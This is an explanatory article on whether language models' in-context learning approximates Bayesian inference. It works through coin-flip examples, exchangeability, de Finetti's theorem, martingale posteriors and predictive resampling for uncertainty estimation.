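# Is in-context learning Bayesian? Exchangeability and the uncertainty estimates that depend on it

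## What does it mean for in-context learning to be Bayesian?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, stay the same. A prompt for sorting restaurant reviews might look like this:

- "The soup arrived cold." → negative
- "We are going back on Friday." → positive
- "Forty minutes for a salad." → negative
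- "The waiter remembered our names." →

To fill in the last label, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, perhaps 0.93 to "positive", 0.05 to "negative", and the rest to other words. If the labels were "A" and "B", the model could infer what each letter means only from the three finished lines.

Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical account of how to forecast from examples under uncertainty, and many researchers have proposed that in-context learning approximates it. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reviewed and tested those proposals. Whether they are right matters in practice because many methods for measuring a model's uncertainty assume that in-context learning is Bayesian. It does not seem to be exactly Bayesian, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language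 models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. It is still unclear how large the departures are, and which of the uncertainty estimates remain reliable despite them.

A Bayesian forecaster supposes that some unobserved quantity governs the examples. For the reviews it might be the rule that links a review to its label. The general name is the latent parameter, written θ. The prior, $p(\theta)$, spreads probability over the possible values of θ before any example arrives. The likelihood, $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, is the probability of a label $y$ for an input $x$ if θ were known. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the examples $D$ and rescales the result, which gives the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$. Averaging the likelihood of a new label over the posterior then gives the posterior predictive, the forecast for the next case:

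$$p(y_{n+1} \mid x_{n+1}, D) = \int p(y_{n+1} \mid x_{n+1}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

A language model supplies only the left-hand side, the forecast. Nobody specifies a prior for it, and it doesn't output a posterior. As a result, *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes, training sets the balance between prior and likelihood, and the user can't adjust it separately. Calling in-context learning Bayesian therefore means that the model's forecasts match those that some prior and some likelihood would produce, however the network computes them.

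### A coin of unknown bias

One example we can work by hand is a coin that lands heads with unknown probability θ. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, 2026) and Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, 2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on simulated flips of such coins so that they could check the networks against the exact answer.

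Suppose that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, and that ten flips give seven heads. For a coin of bias θ, any particular run of seven heads and three tails has probability $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. The prior is flat, so the posterior has this same shape, and rescaling it to a total area of 1 gives

$$p(\theta \mid D) = 1320\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3,$$

which statisticians call the Beta(8,4) distribution. In general, $h$ heads and $t$ tails turn the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), into Beta(1+$h$, 1+$t$). If θ were known, the chance of heads would be θ itself, so the posterior predictive is simply the posterior mean, 8/(8+4) = 2/3. That is a little below the observed frequency of 0.7, because the flat prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail. For any record of $n$ flips the forecast is $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

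Now score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next flip is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.2222, and it has two sources. Even someone who knew θ exactly could not call the flip. Averaged over the posterior, this randomness contributes 0.2051, the aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining 0.0171 is the variance of θ itself, the epistemic uncertainty, which more flips would reduce. By the law of total variance the parts add up:

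$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D)}_{0.2222} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta) \mid D]}_{0.2051} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid D)}_{0.0171}$$

Under a uniform prior, the epistemic share is exactly 1/($n$+3) regardless of how the flips came out, so it is 1/13 after ten flips and 1/103 after a hundred. The aleatoric figure, 0.2051, is only an estimate. It is the average of θ(1−θ) over all the values of θ that ten flips leave plausible, while the coin's true noise is θ(1−θ) at its actual θ. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) state in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* that the estimate converges to the true noise if the posterior concentrates on the right parameter, which requires the statistical model to contain that parameter.

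A forecast alone does not show how much of its uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a fair coin with a coin whose outcome would be fully known after a single toss, such as one with the same unknown face on both sides. The forecast for either coin is 1/2, with a variance of 0.25, but that variance is entirely aleatoric for the fair coin and entirely epistemic for the other. A language model's probability for the next label is the same kind of forecast, so it is not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

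Labels with several categories have no natural variance, and for them researchers usually split entropy instead. Entropy rests on log loss, the standard score for a probability forecast: minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and a forecast of 2/3 for heads costs 0.585 bits if the coin shows heads and 1.585 if it shows tails. Entropy is the average cost when outcomes really do follow the forecast, here 0.918 bits. It divides in the same way as the variance:

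$$\underbrace{H[p(Y \mid D)]}_{0.918} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[H[p(Y \mid \theta)]\big]}_{0.861} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta \mid D)}_{0.057}$$

The epistemic term is the mutual information between the next flip and θ, which Jayasekera and colleagues interpret in two equivalent ways. The first is how much the next outcome would reduce uncertainty about θ, on average. The second is an average disagreement between forecasts, measured by the KL divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. (If heads has probability 2/3, forecasting the raw frequency of 0.7 adds 0.0037 bits of expected loss per flip.) To get the mutual information, we take the expected extra loss from using the pooled forecast, 2/3, when a particular θ is true, and average it over the posterior. If all the plausible values of θ give nearly the same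 forecast, the epistemic term is small because learning more about θ would barely change the forecast for the next flip.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The final answer depended only on the counts of heads and tails. The forecasts along the way do depend on the order of the flips, but their product does not, as the three arrangements of two heads and one tail show. Each entry is the probability of the observed flip under the rule $(h+1)/(n+2)$.

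| Sequence | First flip | Second flip | Third flip | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads, tails | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| heads, tails, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| tails, heads, heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

Observations with this property are exchangeable: their joint probability stays the same under every reordering σ,

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = p(y_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, y_{\sigma(n)}).$$

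Exchangeable flips need not be independent. Seeing one head raises the forecast probability of heads on the next flip from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas a forecaster who treated the flips as independent could never learn from them.

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability and Bayesian structure are equivalent for infinite sequences. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reviews the theorem and later results that build on it. One direction has a one-line proof. If we draw θ from a prior and repeatedly flip a coin of bias θ, the resulting sequence is exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence given θ is a product, which doesn't depend on the order of its factors, and averaging over θ doesn't change that.

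The converse is the surprising half. Suppose only that a distribution over zeros and ones is exchangeable at every length $n$. Then there is exactly one distribution μ over the biases from 0 to 1 such that

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \theta^{y_i}(1-\theta)^{1-y_i}\, d\mu(\theta) \quad \text{for every } n.$$

In other words, the sequence is a mixture of independent draws, and μ is the prior. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the result well beyond binary sequences.

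This converse makes the theorem useful for language models because nobody has to find a prior inside the network. If the product of the model's successive forecasts is an exchangeable distribution at every sequence length, then a prior and a likelihood exist that would reproduce those forecasts, and each forecast is a posterior predictive. Falck and colleagues therefore treat exchangeability as equivalent to Bayesian in-context learning when the examples are independent draws from one source. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) surveys the statistical tradition of starting with forecasts and deriving parameters from them.

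The theorem guarantees that a prior exists, but not necessarily a sensible one. For example, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 1/2 before every flip makes exchangeable predictions, but the implied prior puts all its weight on the fair coin, so no run of heads can shift it. "Bayesian" can therefore mean coherent under some prior, or it can mean in agreement with the particular prior and likelihood that generated the data, and a model could meet the first standard without meeting the second. Filbry and colleagues examined language models for both internal consistency and the ability to recover an externally specified posterior.

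### Why the sequence has to be endless

Drawing both balls without replacement from an urn that holds one marked 0 and one marked 1 gives 01 or 10, each with probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. No mixture of coins can produce this distribution, because the mixture would have to meet two incompatible conditions. If θ is a coin's probability of giving 1 and μ is the distribution of θ across the mixture, ruling out 11 requires $\int \theta^2 d\mu(\theta) = 0$, which puts all the weight on θ = 0, and ruling out 00 requires $\int (1-\theta)^2 d\mu(\theta) = 0$, which puts all the weight on θ = 1. Gavalakis and colleagues credit this counterexample to Persi Diaconis.

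The problem is that draws without replacement are negatively correlated, since drawing a 1 leaves fewer 1s. Flips of a coin with unknown bias are positively correlated, since each head is some evidence for a bias towards heads. The note *Characterising Infinite Exchangeability by Positive Correlation* shows that the covariance of two observations in an infinite exchangeable sequence equals the variance of their conditional mean given the latent parameter, so it cannot be negative. In the two-ball urn the covariance is −1/4. In the coin example, after the ten flips, the eleventh and twelfth have a covariance of 0.0171, which is the epistemic variance expressed as a relation between observable flips.

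A prompt has finite room, so an endless sequence of examples is always an idealization. Fortunately the discrepancy shrinks as the sequence gets longer. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman considered the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable observations, each of which can take $c$ values. They proved that the distribution of those $k$ lies within

$$\frac{2ck}{n}$$

of some mixture of independent, identically distributed draws. If the number of values is infinite, the bound becomes $k(k-1)/n$. Distance here is variation distance, twice the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof compares drawing from an urn with and without replacement. When the urn holds far more balls than one draws, putting them back hardly matters.

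For ten flips out of an exchangeable thousand, the bound is 2 × 2 × 10/1000 = 0.04, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.02. For both draws from the two-ball urn, the bound $k(k-1)/n$ equals 1. The true distance is also 1, because the two draws always differ, while two flips of any one coin differ with probability at most 1/2. A model that is exchangeable over only ten examples may therefore differ noticeably from every Bayesian forecaster, but one that is exchangeable over a thousand is close to Bayesian on the first ten.

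### Exchangeable data and exchangeable models

Two different things can be exchangeable here, and discussions of in-context learning often run them together. One is the process that generates the examples. The other is the language model's own distribution over sequences, which comes from multiplying its successive forecasts:

$$p_M(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_M(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

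Aswadi and colleagues use separate symbols for the distribution of the data and the distribution of the model's forecasts. Falck and colleagues describe a trial of a headache drug with 100 patients. The trial is designed so that the order of the patients is irrelevant, which makes the data exchangeable. Suppose the company running the trial stops after 50 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50. The trial's design does not prevent the model's forecasts from depending on the order, and Jayasekera and colleagues note that language models' forecasts often do. De Finetti's theorem gives a prior for an exchangeable distribution, so if only the data's distribution is exchangeable, the theorem does not apply to the model.

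Order sometimes carries information, as in a week of temperature readings or a list whose first entry fixes what the labels mean, and a model that ignored it would forecast worse. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, therefore count only "task-preserving" reorderings, which leave the statistical problem unchanged.

A model can fail to be exchangeable even if the order of the examples in the prompt doesn't affect its next forecast. Mittal and colleagues give a counterexample with three observations, each 0 or 1. Their model forecasts 0 with probability 1/3 for each of the first two observations. For the third, the probability of a 0 is the average of the first two values, so swapping them never changes the forecast. But the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1 = 4/9, while its reordering 1, 0, 1 has probability 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2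 = 1/9. Exchangeability also constrains how forecasts at different lengths relate to each other. This model violates one such constraint, the martingale property, which requires the forecast for any later observation to equal the forecast for the next one.

Exchangeability here applies to whole examples. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and shuffling the tokens in a sentence usually destroys its meaning. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, therefore apply exchangeability to complete documents or question-answer pairs. In the restaurant prompt, the completed lines can be reordered, but each review must keep its own label and word order. Jayasekera and colleagues use a slightly weaker version, which requires only that the joint probability of the labels, given the inputs, stay the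 same when the input-label pairs are reordered. That suits classification, where the model has to predict the label but not what the next customer will write.

### Measuring the distance from a Bayesian forecast

Chlon and colleagues separate the structural question of whether a model's forecasts obey every invariance that a Bayesian model implies from the operational question of how much more log loss it incurs than a Bayesian reference. A model that is not exactly exchangeable fails the structural test but can still incur very little excess loss. When the data come from the reference, the expected excess over $n$ observations is the sum of the KL divergences from the reference's forecasts to the model's at each step.

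The extra log loss from forecasting the raw frequency depends on how many flips the prompt contains. On the eleventh flip of the coin above, it is only 0.0037 bits. But after a single head, the same method forecasts heads with certainty, so a tail on the next flip gives an infinite log loss. An average taken only over long prompts would miss this.

Two other standards, calibration and coverage, compare the model's predictions with what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 occur. Coverage is how often intervals or sets contain the true value. For the coin, the central 95% of Beta(8,4) runs from about 0.39 to 0.89. Intervals built this way contain the true bias 95% of the time if the coins' biases come from a uniform distribution. If the biases come from a different distribution,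 coverage can be higher or lower, even though every calculation follows Bayes' rule. In an extreme case, the forecaster who always announces 1/2 is coherent but badly calibrated on any coin that lands heads nine times in ten.

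## How can predicted future examples reveal uncertainty about a hidden parameter?

A language model only gives predictions, so we have to infer its uncertainty about a hidden parameter from what it predicts about observable data.

De Finetti regarded parameters as "metaphysical" and wanted probabilities only for observables. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn this position into a method. They attribute statistical uncertainty to missing observations. Someone who had seen every past and future flip of a coin would know its long-run frequency of heads, and therefore its bias. After only ten flips, that person would be uncertain about the bias because they don't know how the remaining flips will land.

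The drug trial with 100 patients works the same way as the coin, except that the number of missing outcomes is finite rather than infinite. Halfway through, the success rate among all 100 patients is uncertain only because 50 outcomes are missing. If we fill in those 50 many times, drawing them from the forecasts each time, the variation in the resulting success rates is our uncertainty about the true one.

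The approach requires only a way to forecast future examples. Simeone and Romano (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that, with today's large pretrained models, a good forecaster may be easier to obtain than a suitable prior and likelihood.

### Generating the missing flips

Fong and colleagues call the procedure predictive resampling:

1. Start from the $n$ observed examples.
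2. Compute the forecast for the next example and draw one example from it.
3. Add the drawn example to the data as if it were real, and return to step 2 until there are $m$ imagined examples.
4. Record the quantity of interest, such as the share of heads or the final forecast.
5. Go back to the $n$ observed examples and repeat, many times.

Step 3 is essential. If we drew every imagined flip from the original forecast of 2/3, without feeding the results back in, the share of heads would approach 2/3 in every run and the spread across runs would shrink to zero.

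Take the coin after seven heads and three tails. The first imagined flip is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 9/13, or 0.692. Otherwise it is tails, and the forecast falls to 8/13, or 0.615. The average is still

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Imagined flips move the forecast within each run, but they can't move it on average, because they contain no new evidence about the coin. This is the martingale property. For every possible outcome $y$ and every number of steps $k \geq 1$,

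$$p(Y_{n+k}=y \mid y_{1:n}) = p(Y_{n+1}=y \mid y_{1:n}).$$

Statisticians also call such a sequence conditionally identically distributed. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Here, the quantity is the forecast.

The forecast changes less and less as a run goes on, because one flip among hundreds has little effect. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 gives its limit. Suppose that θ comes from a prior, that the observations are independent given θ, and that different values of θ produce different distributions. Then, with probability 1, the posterior mean converges to the θ that generated the observations. Drawing θ directly from the posterior is therefore equivalent to generating endless future data from the posterior predictive and taking the value the posterior mean converges to.

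Fong and colleagues demonstrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution whose mean is unknown. They extend these ten observations with 1,000 imagined ones, and repeat this many times. Each run settles near a different value, and the distribution of these values nearly matches the exact posterior.

Their next step is to drop the prior and the likelihood and keep the procedure. Let $\theta(\cdot)$ be a rule that computes the quantity of interest from a complete sequence. It could be a mean, a median, or whatever minimizes some chosen loss. The martingale posterior is the distribution of the result over all the ways of completing the data:

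$$\Pi_\infty(A \mid y_{1:n}) = P\big(\theta(y_{1:n}, Y_{n+1:\infty}) \in A \mid y_{1:n}\big).$$

If the forecasts come from a prior and a likelihood, and the quantity is the likelihood's parameter, this distribution is the ordinary posterior. The definition also applies to a forecaster with no stated prior, such as a language model, as long as the long-run results exist. The martingale property guarantees that they exist and that the limiting distribution agrees on average with the current forecast.

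In the simplest case, a forecaster always gives heads a probability equal to its observed frequency. After seven heads in ten flips, the martingale posterior is Beta(7,3), with mean 0.7 and variance 0.0191, slightly more than the 0.0171 under the flat prior. This procedure is the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981. But after a single flip that lands heads, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 1, so every imagined flip is heads and the martingale posterior has no spread. Such certainty is absurd after one flip, even though the forecasts satisfy the martingale property. Predictive resampling shows the uncertainty that the forecasts imply, whether or not it is reasonable.

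Classification is more complicated because an imagined example needs an input, such as a review in the restaurant prompt, as well as a label. According to *Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026), the usual solution is to resample the observed inputs and generate only new labels for them.

### Why one forecast is not enough

Each coin in the table below has a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. The first has a known bias of 2/3. The second is the coin after ten flips. The third has two heads with probability 2/3, and otherwise has two tails.

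| Coin | Heads next | Heads after one imagined head | Two imagined heads | Excess over 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bias | 0.6667 | 0.6667 | 0.4444 | 0 |
| Seven heads in ten | 0.6667 | 0.6923 | 0.4615 | 0.0171 |
| Same face twice | 0.6667 | 1 | 0.6667 | 0.2222 |

The forecast for the next flip is the same for all three coins, but the joint probability of two heads is not. If the flips were independent it would be (2/3)², or 0.4444, and the excess over that figure is exactly the epistemic variance. Given θ, two heads have probability θ², so under the posterior

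$$P(\text{two heads}\mid D)-P(\text{heads}\mid D)^2=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2\mid D]-\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid D]^2=\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid D).$$

Falck and colleagues point out that forecasts for whole sequences identify the distribution over a coin's bias, which a forecast for a single flip cannot do. They also show that for a Bayesian model any two future flips can serve as the pair, because the expected value of their product is the same whichever two are chosen. Longer runs reveal more about the posterior, because the probability of $k$ imagined heads in a row is the posterior average of $\theta^k$. Since $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, these averages for all $k$ determine the whole posterior.

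In principle, then, two forecasts are enough to compute the epistemic variance without sampling. If $p_1$ is the probability of heads now and $p_2$ is the probability after appending one head to the prompt, the variance is $p_1(p_2-p_1)$. For the coin, that is 2/3 × 1/39, or about 0.0171. But because the difference of 1/39 is so small, an error of 0.01 in $p_2$ changes the estimate by 39%. Estimating the variance from sampled pairs of flips is no easier. Even if we already know that the mean is 2/3, it takes about 17,000 pairs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the variance.

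### How long the imagined runs must be

Long runs give the whole distribution and not just its variance, but every real run has to stop, and stopping introduces an error whose direction depends on what we record. Suppose we record the final forecast after $m$ imagined flips. Its variance across runs is

$$\frac{m}{m+12}\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid D),$$

which is always too small. The 12 is made up of the ten observed flips and the two that the flat prior is worth. Someone who has seen $m$ more flips still doesn't know θ exactly, and the final forecast averages over this remaining uncertainty instead of displaying it.

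If we record the frequency of heads among the $m$ imagined flips, the variance is instead

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid D)+\frac{0.2051}{m},$$

which is always too large. The extra term is the aleatoric variance of a single flip divided by $m$, the ordinary noise in any average. A third option, which follows the definition of Fong and colleagues most directly, is the frequency among all the flips, observed and imagined together. Here are the three variances as multiples of the correct one:

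| Imagined flips | Final forecast | Frequency, imagined flips | Frequency, all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 13.00 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The final forecast reaches 95% of the correct variance after 228 imagined flips. In this example, the first two errors are reciprocals of each other, so the geometric mean of those two variances is correct at any length. This is a coincidence of the coin model and can't be relied on for a language model.

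The imagined sequence must be long relative to the number of real observations. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) applies the method to data on directions, such as compass bearings, and finds the same pattern. With 500 real observations, even 1,000 imagined steps miss about a third of the variance. Battaglia and colleagues show that, in general, the ratio of imagined to real observations must keep increasing as the number of real observations grows.

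When the missing variance is predictable, adding it to short runs takes less computation than extending them. *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* (2024) compares runs of length 30 with runs of length 20,000, which are exact for practical purposes. The short runs give a distribution that is noticeably too narrow. Adding normally distributed noise to the end of each short run, with the variance that the rest of the run would have contributed, gives a result very close to the exact one. Using a normal approximation from the start works less well because the true distribution is skewed, and the first few imagined observations account for most of the skew. However, the correction requires knowing how quickly the forecaster learns, which would have to be estimated for a language model.

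No correction is needed when the quantity of interest describes a finite population. In the drug trial, stopping after 50 imagined patients gives the right uncertainty about the success rate among those 100 patients, provided that the forecasts are right. But it would understate the uncertainty about the drug's success rate in general.

### How much consistency the method needs

Exchangeability is stronger than the martingale property. Swapping the next flip with a later one doesn't change an exchangeable distribution, so both flips must have the same forecast given the observed flips. The martingale property does not imply exchangeability, and *Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2004) gives several counterexamples, including one that fits the coin example.

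Suppose an urn holds eight white balls and four red ones, and each ball drawn is returned along with one more of the same colour. If white stands for heads, this urn reproduces the forecasts for the coin exactly. Now suppose the second draw adds two balls instead of one. The martingale property still holds, because on average the added balls have the same mix of colours as the urn. But the draws are no longer exchangeable, because the second draw changes the urn more than the first does. White-white-red and white-red-white each have probability 0.123, while red-white-white has probability 0.137.

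The change also breaks the two-flip shortcut. The first and second draws have a covariance of 0.0171, but the second and third have a covariance of 0.0308. From the third draw onwards the urn follows the ordinary rule again, so the rest of the sequence is exchangeable and every pair in it has a covariance of 0.0188. This is also the variance of the long-run share of white balls, which predictive resampling would give. Similarly, Berti and colleagues prove that if we discard more and more early observations from any sequence with the martingale property, the distribution of the rest approaches an exchangeable one. They also cite Olav Kallenberg's result that a sequence with the martingale property is exchangeable if and only if it is stationary, meaning that a block of consecutive observations has the same distribution wherever it starts.

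Approaching exchangeability in the long run does not always make the uncertainty estimate reliable. Another of their counterexamples takes an exchangeable sequence and freezes it at a random moment, so that the last value repeats forever. If the moment of freezing is independent of the flips, the martingale property still holds. But for the coin, every run would end in all heads or all tails. In two thirds of the runs the long-run frequency would be 1, and in the rest it would be 0. The variance would be 0.2222, so predictive resampling would count all the uncertainty as epistemic. A text generator that sometimes gets stuck repeating itself could therefore pass a check of average forecasts and still give a useless estimate.

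A forecaster can be insensitive to the order of the prompt without having the martingale property, as in the three-observation model of Mittal and colleagues. The reverse is also possible, as in the modified urn. If observations can take only two values, a forecaster with both properties is exchangeable, because the martingale property makes the next two outcomes interchangeable and later forecasts don't depend on which came first. With three or more values, the two properties together don't guarantee exchangeability.

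Any trained network can be expected to satisfy the martingale property only approximately. Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables*, measure the violation at each step by comparing the forecast for the next observation with the forecast for the one after it, and taking the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. They prove that if these differences have a finite sum over the infinite sequence, the sequence still becomes exchangeable in the long run, so a form of martingale posterior exists.

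In one of their examples, the sequence converges to a biased limit. The forecaster fits a normal distribution to the data so far, using the sample mean and variance, and draws the next value from it. Each draw multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/($n$+1)², where $n$ is the number of values so far. These reductions have a finite total, which is why the sequence converges. Starting from ten observations, the variance ends up on average at 10/11 of its original value, or 9% too low. A violation that didn't fade would be worse. If every imagined flip pushed the forecast up by 0.001, the forecast would move by 0.23 over the 228 flips that the truncation formula requires, which is more than the posterior standard deviation of 0.13.

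Approximate forecasts can still work very well. Battaglia and colleagues start from a fast approximation to a Bayesian posterior that treats the parameters as independent, and so misses the dependence between them. When they use it only to generate forecasts for predictive resampling, the resulting distribution recovers much of that dependence. For one normal model, they prove that the KL divergence from this distribution to the exact posterior falls in proportion to $1/n^2$, while the divergence for the original approximation does not shrink to zero. Their forecaster refits a known statistical model after every imagined observation, which keeps its errors small and regular. Whether a language model's errors are also small and regular has to be tested empirically.

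### Does accurate prediction give accurate uncertainty?

Language models learn by minimizing log loss on sequences, and Ye and Namkoong argue that this is the right objective for measuring uncertainty too. Suppose that both the true process and the model satisfy the martingale property. Each then has a long-run distribution, $p_\infty$ for the truth and $\hat p_\infty$ for the model, and the model's average log loss over a long sequence approaches the expected log loss of predicting with $\hat p_\infty$ when $p_\infty$ is true. The gap between this and the best achievable loss is the KL divergence between the two. If τ is the long-run average of some bounded function $g$ of the observations, such as the frequency of heads, then up to a constant factor

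$$|\hat\tau-\tau^*| \lesssim \|g\|_\infty \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\infty\,\|\,\hat p_\infty)}.$$

In the coin example, forecasting 0.7 when the true chance is 2/3 gives an excess loss of 0.0037 bits per flip. For a loss of that size, such a bound limits the error in the frequency to 0.036, and the actual error is 0.033.

Ye and Namkoong trained small transformers on simulated linear regressions, generated 200 further observations in each run, and compared the fitted coefficients with the exact posterior. With one input variable, the KL divergence fell from 10.7 for a network trained on sequences of length 2 to 0.083 for length 8 and 0.023 for length 128. With eight input variables, it was still 0.19 at length 128. So a network trained on long enough sequences can learn to represent uncertainty about a parameter it never observes, at least in small, simple settings.

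The theorem assumes an exact martingale, though, and a model that forecasts the next example very well can be much less reliable at generating long futures. One reason is that the loss is not very sensitive to errors in the dependence between observations. A forecaster who ignored the eleventh flip when forecasting the twelfth would add only 0.0042 bits to the average loss, even though the dependence between those two flips determines the epistemic variance. Small errors also accumulate. With an excess loss of 0.001 bits per step, a run of 228 steps has a total excess of 0.23 bits, and Pinsker's inequality then allows the probabilities of some events concerning the whole run to be off by as much as 0.28.

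Mittal and colleagues compared the two uses of a model in 2025. In one-step inference, the model forecasts every future observation from the real data alone. In multi-step inference, it generates them in sequence and conditions on its own earlier outputs. The researchers proved that, for a model with correct forecasts, the extra log loss of the one-step method is the sum of the mutual information between each future observation and the generated ones before it. For the coin, the second flip adds the same 0.0042 bits. As the run gets longer, the amount added per flip rises towards 0.057 bits, which is the mutual information between a flip and θ.

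The difference between multi-step and one-step inference is larger when somebody has to act on the uncertainty. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. A popular strategy, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible average payoff for each option and picks the highest. Multi-step inference draws a long-run average, while one-step inference draws a single payoff, with noise that doesn't shrink as data accumulates. If one option always pays 0 and the other is already known to pay 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a single simulated payoff from the better option falls below 0 about 31% of the time. The player therefore keeps choosing the worse option that often and loses an average of about 0.15 per round, however long the game lasts. Mittal and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, one-step inference makes the total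 loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas with proper Thompson sampling it grows at most in proportion to the square root of that number.

They then trained one transformer for each of two options with normally distributed payoffs and played 100 rounds, averaging over 1,000 draws of the true means. Multi-step inference reduced regret (the payoff lost by not always choosing the better option) by up to 60%. In a second experiment, the network chose which inputs to have labelled, and multi-step inference reached the same predictive accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels. Both experiments used simulated data from the kind of process the networks had trained on, so their one-step forecasts were probably close to correct. A general-purpose language model lacks this close match to its training data, and its imagined examples could distort its later predictions before the noise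 has averaged out.

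## Why would training make a transformer predict like a Bayesian?

The networks in those bandit experiments were used on the same kind of data they were trained on. In that situation, a well-trained network should forecast like a Bayesian, because training lowers the average log loss and no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive.

### The argument from log loss

Suppose each training sequence comes from a fresh task. A simulator draws θ from a distribution $\pi(\theta)$ and then draws the examples given θ. The network receives a prompt $c$ of labelled examples and a new input $x$, but not θ, and outputs a forecast $q(y \mid x, c)$ for the label.

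Now fix one prompt and consider all the training sequences that begin with it. Their next labels follow the conditional distribution $p(y \mid x, c)$, so the expected log loss on this prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid x, c)] = H[p(\cdot \mid x, c)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

The entropy doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if $q = p$, so the best possible forecast is $q = p$. If the inputs carry no information about θ, this forecast is the posterior predictive with π as the prior. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) states this as a theorem and then tests which networks come close to the optimum.

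A network can predict like a Bayesian without anything inside it that looks like a prior. In the coin example, suppose the training coins have uniformly distributed biases. Out of 1,980,000 sequences of eleven flips, about 1,500 will begin with any particular arrangement of seven heads and three tails, and the eleventh flip will be heads in about 1,000 of those. A network that matches this frequency forecasts a 2/3 chance of heads, the same answer Bayes' rule gave.

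The best forecast depends on the training coins. If every training coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, then seven heads in ten flips favour 0.8 by 256 to 1, and the best forecast rises to 0.798.

This argument describes the best forecaster, and a real network can fall short of it. The network may be too small to compute the posterior predictive, optimization may settle on a worse solution, or the training sample may be too small to represent π. A network with nearly perfect average loss can still make large errors on rare prompts. For example, if the coins' biases are uniformly distributed, only about one training sequence in 4.8 billion begins with thirty flips that alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads. The posterior predictive for the next flip is 1/2, but a network that confidently continued the pattern would have almost the same average training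 loss.

The argument also doesn't guarantee exchangeability. The forecaster with the lowest expected loss reproduces the training distribution, so its sequences are exchangeable only if the training sequences are. For text, this forecaster is just the conditional distribution of the next token given the earlier ones. Whether that amounts to learning a task from examples depends on how the text was produced.

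### Early accounts

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a structure for text that would lead a model trained on it to predict like a Bayesian. In this account, each document has a latent concept, such as the format of a short biography. Given the concept, the words follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and each state produces a word. The training corpus mixes documents with many concepts, so predicting the next word well requires inferring the document's concept from the words so far. The examples in a prompt then serve as evidence about the concept they share.

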